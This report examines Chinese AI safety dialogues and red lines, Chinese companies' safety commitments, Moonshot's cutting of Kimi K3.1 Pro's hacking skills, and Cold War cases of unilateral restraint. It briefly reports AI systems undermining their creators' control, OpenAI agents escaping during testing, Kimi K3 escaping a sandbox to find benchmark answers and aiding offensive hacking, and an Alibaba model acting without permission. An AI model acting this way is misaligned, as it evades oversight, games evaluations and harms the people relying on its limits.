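In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries meet without officially representing their governments. They can discuss ideas that would seem like official offers if a diplomat raised them. The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

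The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, another American non-profit, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Neither government runs the series, though the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner for the 2025 meeting.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of each statement. Most are computer scientists, but they also include governance specialists, former officials such as Fu Ying (once China's vice minister of foreign affairs), and people from AI companies. The chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

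Participants usually spend the first day or more discussing the risks and possible rules, then turn those discussions into a joint statement. They need a text that people from several countries will sign, so they have a reason to leave out points they disagree on. People can also attend without signing. Zhang Ya-Qin went to the Venice meeting and Zhou went to the Shanghai one, but neither is listed as a signatory for the meeting he attended, and IDAIS doesn't explain why.

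FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists then presented the Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and that the officials were enthusiastic. It doesn't name the officials, and organisers have reason to describe such meetings favourably.

In Shanghai in 2025 they again met senior officials and technology executives. TMTPost reports that the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, also met guests of a larger AI conference, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who had come for the dialogue.

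Other groups run similar talks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip that Americans made to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to find out whether the United States and China had common ground on loss of control of AI. The visitors concluded that the two countries did.

### What the scientists agreed to stop

| Meeting | Main requests | What developers would have to stop |
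|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation | Running any system, including copies, that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A list of red lines | Developing systems that cross them |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification | Developing or deploying systems that they can't show will stay within the lines |
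| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests, verifiable red lines, AI designed to be safe from the start | Letting AI take actions on an agreed list of prohibited ones |

The Beijing statement is the most specific, with five red lines. Under it, an AI system should never copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, act to unduly increase its power, or give substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK reports the other two, that an AI system shouldn't carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or deceive its creators about whether it is likely to cross one of the other lines.

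The rule on self-improvement matters most to the current debate about slowing down. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* extends it to an AI system that creates new systems at least as capable as itself. But the rule only forbids this "without explicit human approval and assistance". If employees approve each training run and help with it, AI can do nearly all of the research without breaking the rule. The rule would therefore allow most of the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow.

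Some Chinese researchers are now working towards recursive self-improvement. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) covers *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September report from leading universities and technology companies. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu who signed the Venice statement, now calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". None of this necessarily breaks the Beijing rule, but signing it hasn't kept Zhipu away from the subject.

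The scientists' Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would shift the burden of proof to developers by making them show their own governments that their systems won't cross the red lines. If nobody could tell whether a model was safe, the developer would have to wait. This is stricter than the American companies' commitments, which depend partly on what rivals do.

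The Venice statement also suggests enforcing the standards by making market access depend on compliance. That would give China little leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither offers its models there, but it could affect Chinese companies that want foreign customers.

Any such system would depend on checks that both countries trust. Dong, at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Chinese, American and other scientists could work out how to check an AI system independently without exposing its weights or trade secrets.

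The scientists in Shanghai focused on deception. They wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification, so that each country could check whether others were respecting the red lines.

The dialogues have produced much more detail on what everyone should stop doing than on what would happen if only one side stopped. They are therefore more useful for drafting an agreement than for predicting how China would respond to a pause by Anthropic.

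IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026 but seems not to have published a statement from it. Chinese scientists continued to work with foreign colleagues in other ways. People from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed a scientific meeting in May and is meant to increase investment in safety research. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

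### CnAISDA, China's answer to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit that China attended. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese equivalent. This led to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in Paris in February 2025. Because it is a network, the Chinese government did not have to choose one group over the others.

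Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Yao, Xue and Zeng all helped build it, and Fu Ying is its best-known advocate. The founding document calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence. It also says countries should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which is close to the dialogues' wording.

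CnAISDA has little power to act on any of this. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year. CnAISDA didn't test models itself, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English, and safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

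Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably supports the organization mainly to have a place in international discussions. During a slowdown, the organization could give American evaluators someone to talk to, but it couldn't order a Chinese company to postpone a training run or confirm that a company had done so.

### "Development is paramount"

Tsinghua also co-hosted the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. The South China Morning Post reported the next day that senior Chinese experts there had rejected the American calls to slow down. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the newspaper's account.

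Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't curb progress over any single worry. He made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This exception could be large, since it overlaps with the fears behind the Beijing red lines. Gao and Yao may therefore disagree more about how soon such systems will arrive than about whether to restrict them.

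Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for laws requiring companies to report incidents.

The comparison supports caution more than Gong may have intended. Aviation regulators let Boeing design aircraft as quickly as it likes, but they don't let an unproven one carry passengers, and they ground aircraft after accidents. In March 2019 China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second fatal crash. The United States followed only two days later, because everyone could see the accident and no airline gained a lasting advantage by continuing to fly. Approval before release is less protective for AI than for aircraft, because AI systems can escape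 during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, before there is any product to approve.

Xue, who chaired the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, regulators may be unable to restrict only the dangerous systems, as Gao's approach requires, and developers would have to stop some distance short of their limits.

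The panellists still saw room for cooperation with the United States. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The new incident channel lacks these details. Xinhua's report on the forum that evening covered the opening speeches but didn't mention the argument about slowing down.

### Have the scientists changed policy?

Xue is the clearest link between a scientist's words and official ones. He chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to ensure that AI is always under human control. Xi Jinping used almost the same phrase in his July 2026 warning. The similarity may reflect scientists' influence, but a government that wants control over most things would probably want to control AI without a scientist's advice.

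CnAISDA called for early-warning thresholds in February 2025. That April, the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The leaders may have listened to the scientists, but the scientists could equally have borrowed language that officials already liked. China's UN ambassador had already asked for "risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting.

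In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might form aims that people never intended and endanger humanity's existence. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the most strongly worded warning of its kind to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the literature on advanced AI rather than from ordinary Chinese emergency planning, so its appearance in a Party journal suggests, more strongly than general wording would, that the scientific debate has reached senior officials. The article doesn't show that these seven scientists were responsible, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

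There are good reasons to doubt that the scientists have much influence over what China does. People who accept an invitation to a meeting on extreme risks probably already take those risks seriously. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" about the red lines, but that is weak evidence of what scientists who weren't there think. Gao Wen signed none of the four statements. The participants also have no authority to commit their governments, and a company executive's signature doesn't bind the company.

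Some American sceptics go further and suspect that talk of AI safety in China is mostly for foreigners. The defence expert Thomas Mahnken told Congress in 2025 that he suspected China had no parallel debate about the risks. CnAISDA's English-only website fits that suspicion, but the scientists' own remarks don't. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. It acknowledges that some experts may comment on safety partly to look far-sighted, which seems more plausible than a campaign to deceive Americans.

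The scientists have probably helped make loss of control a respectable subject in Beijing, without persuading anyone in power to slow AI down. Their influence could grow after an accident. Singer and colleagues expect that a major incident could quickly turn official attention from promoting innovation to managing risk, and the scientists already have a list of red lines to offer. If an American company slowed down after a dangerous test result and shared the evidence, they would have a much better argument for China to slow down too than if the company only said it was being careful.

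## What Chinese AI companies have promised and done about safety

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have promised not to build a model whose risks they can't control. None seems to have published the plan that was supposed to explain how they would keep that promise. Moonshot has promised much less, but in October 2026 it deliberately made its newest model worse at hacking before giving it away.

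### The promises

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and check how close its models are to them. If it can't keep the risks below those thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

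That promise could require a company to stop a training run, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own models have crossed them. Companies are supposed to take advice from their home governments and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", but nobody has the power to inspect the companies. The main protection is public scrutiny, since each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

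MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before that summit, MLex (2025) reported. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight, which had missed the deadline, were all three Chinese companies and five of the 17 remaining signatories. Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed its thresholds if it never publishes them.

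In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, signed a separate set of commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), each company committed to put someone in charge of AI safety, protect its data and infrastructure, tell the public what its models can't do, and have experts try to make each model misbehave before releasing or updating it. Moonshot isn't listed as a signatory, but the list covers only the first companies to sign, so it may have joined later.

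In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, but notes that only the Seoul text centres on red lines. The Chinese companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but nothing requires them to stop if a model fails to meet one. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories gave their own accounts of how they had carried out the commitments.

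The Chinese commitments could still become binding. According to Singer, the alliance's earlier recommendations and self-discipline pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, every Chinese developer would face the same duties at once, so none would need to worry that a domestic rival was taking fewer precautions.

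The strictest Chinese document comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, tells developers to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, then sort the results into three zones. A model in the green zone can go on sale as normal, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory tested recent models and put none in the red zone.

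This framework is a template that no company has to use, and nobody would check whether a company that adopted it was following it. The laboratory also isn't one of China's leading commercial developers, so it gives up little by naming a point at which to stop.

### Promise and practice, company by company

The most recent independent ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They gave each company a letter grade in each area they reviewed. The institute converted the grades to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) and averaged them.

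| Company | Seoul commitments | Among first to sign Chinese commitments | Published safety framework | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | None by June 2026 | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | None by June 2026 | 0.87 (D−) |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | None by June 2026 | 0.47 (F) |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | None by December 2025 | Not rated |
| Moonshot | No | No | None by December 2025 | Not rated |

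Anthropic came first with 2.66, but xAI, also American, scored 0.65, below Zhipu and Alibaba. The French company Mistral came last.

These grades partly measure how much a company publishes. The institute relies mainly on public documents and can't verify them, so a careful company that says little can score as badly as a careless one. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Reviewers also weighted the indicators as they chose, and not all of them graded every area, so the 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba isn't meaningful. The institute chose the companies from an April leaderboard, which left out Moonshot and MiniMax. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index doesn't cover anything Chinese companies did in the second half of the year.

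The Future of Life Institute acknowledges another possible bias, which is that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with regulators instead. This is a fair defence for content rules, but the index found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models. A company that waits for government instructions on those risks has none to follow yet. One reviewer called this "complete passivity".

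**DeepSeek** has the weakest record of the three rated companies. It received an F for both risk assessment and safety frameworks, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

**Alibaba** also received an F for risk assessment, but the reviewers credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which a model acted without permission.

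**Zhipu** was more open than the other two, and the reviewers credited its plans for handling incidents and for precautions when its own staff use its models. It later held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing. This was a real test before release, but Zhipu published no thresholds, so outsiders could not tell what result would have stopped the release.

**MiniMax** has signed both sets of commitments, which makes its missing framework harder to excuse. There is too little evidence to judge its testing.

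**Moonshot** had a poor safety record until the autumn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out offensive hacking without objecting. In August, K3 also escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Outsiders can test Chinese models more easily than most American ones because the weights are public, but they usually have to wait until after the release. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, Britain's AISI said in July that it would compare K3 with other models once Moonshot published the weights. A bad result after publication could not stop people from obtaining the model.

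### How Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. As the company increased post-training, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that seems too charitable, since the reinforcement learning included security tasks.

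Moonshot removed the security material from both training stages but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this model with a version trained with the security material included. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target.

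| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2). That fraction understates the effect somewhat, because the last few points before 100% are the hardest to gain. On CAISI's ability scale, the removal cancelled about 27% of the improvement, assuming all the tasks are equally hard. By either measure, the released model is far better at hacking than K3.

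Attackers can use whichever open model is best, which further limits the benefit of removing Kimi's hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model solved 85.7% of the tasks in Moonshot's own tests. Without the removal, attackers could have used a model that solves 90.5%, so Moonshot reduced what they can do by at most 4.8 points on this test.

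Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the missing material back in. That should take more work than removing a model's refusals, because the user has to teach the model something instead of only changing how it responds. But K3.1 Pro is already a very good programmer, so a determined group would start with most of the ability it needs. The removal probably hinders amateurs more than well-funded attackers.

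### Why Moonshot did it

Moonshot curbed hacking ability in its new Kimi model because, it said, it didn't want its open models to go beyond what the best existing models could already do, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It added that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, that open models help defenders check neglected software, and that such abilities should spread gradually. This reasoning resembles Anthropic's for giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. Moonshot may have been matching Western restraint, but it didn't present the curbs as a reply to any American company's pause.

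Domestic rules may also have played a part. About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies in all. Companies would have to register some exports in advance while China finalised the list, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Publishing weights on an American website could plausibly count as an export.

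Moonshot had to remove the data before training the model, so it can't have been reacting to the published draft. It may have known the rules were coming, and Chinese companies often adjust to draft rules before they take effect. But a model that solves 81% of exploit tasks might still fall under the proposed restrictions, so complying with them probably wasn't Moonshot's only aim.

Commercial motives explain the removal at least as well. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and a reputation for arming hackers would have strengthened the case for sanctions and made it harder to win foreign customers. The removal also seems to have cost Moonshot few sales. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%).

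Moonshot probably had all three reasons, and they were easy to act on because it gave up little by doing so. The removal is therefore weak evidence of goodwill, but fairly good evidence of what a Chinese company will do when a safeguard requires little sacrifice. Moonshot also published a comparison of the model with and without the safeguard, which few developers do. Maier suggests asking other companies for the same comparison. Such a comparison would be more useful if an outside evaluator could test both versions, since only Moonshot has the version trained without the removal.

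### Matching safeguards or matching pace

Chinese companies are much more likely to copy particular safeguards than to train more slowly. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down before it does so itself. If adopting a safeguard that requires little sacrifice has a payoff of 1.9 instead of 0 when the rival doesn't adopt it, and the other payoffs stay the same, the developer needs to be only about 9% sure that its rival will adopt it too.

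Chinese companies have shown little sign of offering to match a slower pace. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of a pause, provided that companies in several countries, including China, stopped together and could verify it. The Future of Life Institute describes these statements and mentions none from a Chinese company. The closest Zhipu and MiniMax have come is the promise they signed at Seoul, which would require them to stop a dangerous model but not to slow down because a rival has. Zhipu is also working on models that train themselves.

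Moonshot's aim could nevertheless tie the hacking ability of its open models to the pace of American releases. If American developers released no new models for six months, the best public closed models would stop getting better at hacking. To keep its word, Moonshot would then have to keep its open models at or below that level, though it could still train stronger ones privately. Nobody could enforce this, and DeepSeek and Zhipu haven't clearly adopted the same aim.

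Safeguards of this kind work best against dangers that a company can separate from what it sells. Moonshot could remove hacking material and still sell a model that is excellent at programming. It couldn't do the same for recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries Amodei most, because AI research requires many of the coding and reasoning skills that customers pay for. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot restrained the model's hacking while bringing its general ability closer to the American frontier. A Chinese company could copy every American safeguard against misuse and still erase the lead that an American company was relying on to slow down.

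## What happened when one side stopped first in arms control and biology

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what most of them privately decided when a rival slowed down in 2026. Historians of the Cold War can often tell why a government matched another's restraint or took advantage of it, because they have memoirs, defectors' testimony and declassified documents. The five cases here were chosen to include both failures and successes, so counting them can't show how often restraint works.

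### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, if the Soviet Union did the same. The last American test before the pause was on 30 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped too, as did Britain.

The test ban talks stalled over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Moscow feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable nuclear weapons. A country that isn't cheating can therefore still refuse inspections to hide that it is weaker than it claims.

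On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months. Nikita Khrushchev said Western threats over Germany had forced the decision (Realtime1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). President Kennedy replied that Moscow had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", and the United States tested underground on 15 September (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes the collapse of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides.

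Kennedy was right that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret, because nobody can organise 50 tests in a few days. Monitoring stations could detect large explosions but not the months of planning before them. The United States didn't begin a large series of atmospheric tests until the following April, so the Soviet Union gained a head start of more than seven months. Even so, the moratorium had stopped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing for almost three years without a treaty.

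### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a less risky way for one side to make the first move, which he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A country announces a small concession in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites its rival to respond. It then carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed to reciprocate.

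If the rival reciprocates, the country can make a larger concession next. If the rival doesn't, the country tries another small one, preferably of a different kind. It keeps enough weapons throughout to deter an attack. If the rival exploits a concession, the country retaliates to about the same degree and then resumes making offers.

A slowdown is easier to start in small steps. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side gets 4 if both slow and 2 if both race, while a side that slows alone gets 0. Suppose a developer's rival will slow only in reply, and the chance of a reply is p. If the developer slows completely and waits, its expected payoff is 4p, which is more than the 2 from racing only if p is above one half. If it divides the slowdown into ten equal steps and gives up when the first goes unanswered, it risks only 0.2. Starting is then worth 4p + 1.8(1 − p), which is more than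 2 whenever p is above about 9%.

This assumes that a rival that reciprocates the first step will reciprocate all ten. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who thinks GRIT could help the United States and Russia today, cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the method ensures that a rival that behaved well when little was at stake will do so when it could gain much more by cheating. Osgood's 1980 list of ten criteria put more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first.

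Psychologists have tested Osgood's method, GRIT, in the laboratory. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed strategies. One strategy followed GRIT by stating its intentions, announcing each choice and sometimes retaliating when exploited. Another used its announcements to deceive. A review by Lindskold that year found that such experiments supported the main steps of GRIT.

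Retaliation seems to matter as well as kindness. In another experiment, an opponent matched players' penalties and later began promising to cooperate. Players cooperated more with this opponent at first, but the effect faded, probably because it no longer retaliated when they exploited its promises. These results are encouraging, but each strategy in the 1978 experiment faced only eight groups, and the players had far less at stake than a country's security.

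In a June 1963 speech, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. Bidgood counts this as a use of Osgood's method, GRIT. Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book that somebody had sent him, but that doesn't show he read it. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before the speech, and both could keep testing underground under the treaty, so they might well have reached an agreement without Osgood's method.

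### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain had already given up its programme and proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed a treaty on biological weapons alone until 1971, then helped to write it, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. It signed the treaty in April 1972 while secretly expanding its programme.

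*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how that programme eventually had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants under civilian cover. Western governments learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In the repeated game described earlier, a player gains by cheating if the rival takes too long to discover it, and here discovery took almost two decades.

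The United States ending its biological weapons programme probably wasn't what led the Soviet Union to expand its own, although this looks like the clearest Cold War case of one state exploiting another's restraint. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives a more complicated explanation, based mostly on interviews with scientists because the official documents remain secret. In August 1967, two years before Nixon decided to end the American programme, a Soviet decree called for preparations to match it. By the late 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved so little that military commanders considered closing it.

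Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped to revive the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering and seems to have realised that the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine. He and his allies warned that the United States would use the new techniques to make deadlier germs.

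Many Soviet officials didn't believe the Americans had stopped. The KGB told weapons scientists that the United States was still working on biological weapons and that they therefore had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that he had been shown too little. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it on to the people making the decision.

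There is some evidence that the Soviet Union deliberately exploited Western restraint. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would continue massive military programmes while it improved relations with the West. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the biological weapons programme secret as one of six factors behind the decision to pursue it. A secret weapon was more useful against countries that had stopped preparing for it.

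The Soviet programme would probably have grown even if Nixon had kept the American one, since Ovchinnikov could then have cited a real threat. The United States also gave up little, because its leaders thought biological weapons had little military use. The case is better evidence that a rival can cheat for decades on a treaty that has no inspections than that stopping first makes a rival speed up.

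### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Berg's group feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

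As far as historians know, researchers in every country observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Historians usually explain the compliance by the field's small size. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew each other, and most depended on public grants. A scientist who ignored the pause would also have had trouble publishing the results. Many researchers also feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if scientists did nothing.

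The pause lasted only seven months and came just before the field's commercial boom. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, started in 1976. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the government had approved it. They destroyed the results, but the incident suggests that scientists find it harder to comply when the prize is large and rivals are close.

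Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference, but their government had already ordered a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. There is no sign that the pause affected that programme. Researchers who work openly can therefore join a slowdown while secret work in the same field continues.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and Mikhail Gorbachev invited the United States to do the same. An earlier Soviet message did not make clear whether the halt depended on an American one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, Eugene Carroll, a retired American admiral, called the wording "troublesome" for that reason.

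The United States kept testing but didn't speed up to exploit the moratorium. It conducted 18 tests in 1984, 17 in 1985 and 14 in 1986. Time reported that the Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. The administration also distrusted Moscow, and had told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated an earlier treaty limiting the size of underground tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

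In December 1985, Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined his moratorium on nuclear tests. The next summer, he let a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration still refused to join, which suggests that verification wasn't the main obstacle. In August 1986, Gorbachev argued that countries can't improve nuclear weapons without testing them (Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). Reagan refused to stop testing for the same reason, since he wanted new weapons.

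Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but he couldn't easily keep extending it forever. An American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts noticed that he was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public and might face pressure to resume testing (FBIS, 1986). On 8 December 1986, a group of senior Soviet officials proposed resuming after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). The United States carried out that test on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

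The moratorium followed only part of Osgood's advice. Gorbachev announced it, carried it out and invited a reply, but stopping all tests was a large first step, and he mostly repeated the same offer when the United States ignored it. He later made unilateral cuts as well, which is why *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) applies the method to his whole period in power. A RAND paper, *Gorbachev and GRIT*, questions whether arms control succeeded because of these unilateral actions or despite them. Their effect is hard to isolate because Gorbachev was also negotiating treaties and changing Soviet foreign policy.

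Gorbachev announced another nuclear test moratorium in October 1991, and this time Congress forced an American one within a year. The offer was much the same, but the Soviet Union had since collapsed and American politicians had less reason to want new warheads.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush telephoned Gorbachev to tell him he was about to announce that the United States would withdraw its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove similar weapons from its ships. Gorbachev called back eight days later with matching Soviet withdrawals. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes the records of both calls.

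The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspectors. Historians attribute this mainly to events inside the Soviet Union. Hardliners had attempted a coup in August, the country was breaking up, and both governments feared losing control of small warheads scattered across it. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose, because the Soviet Union's military alliance in eastern Europe had dissolved that summer.

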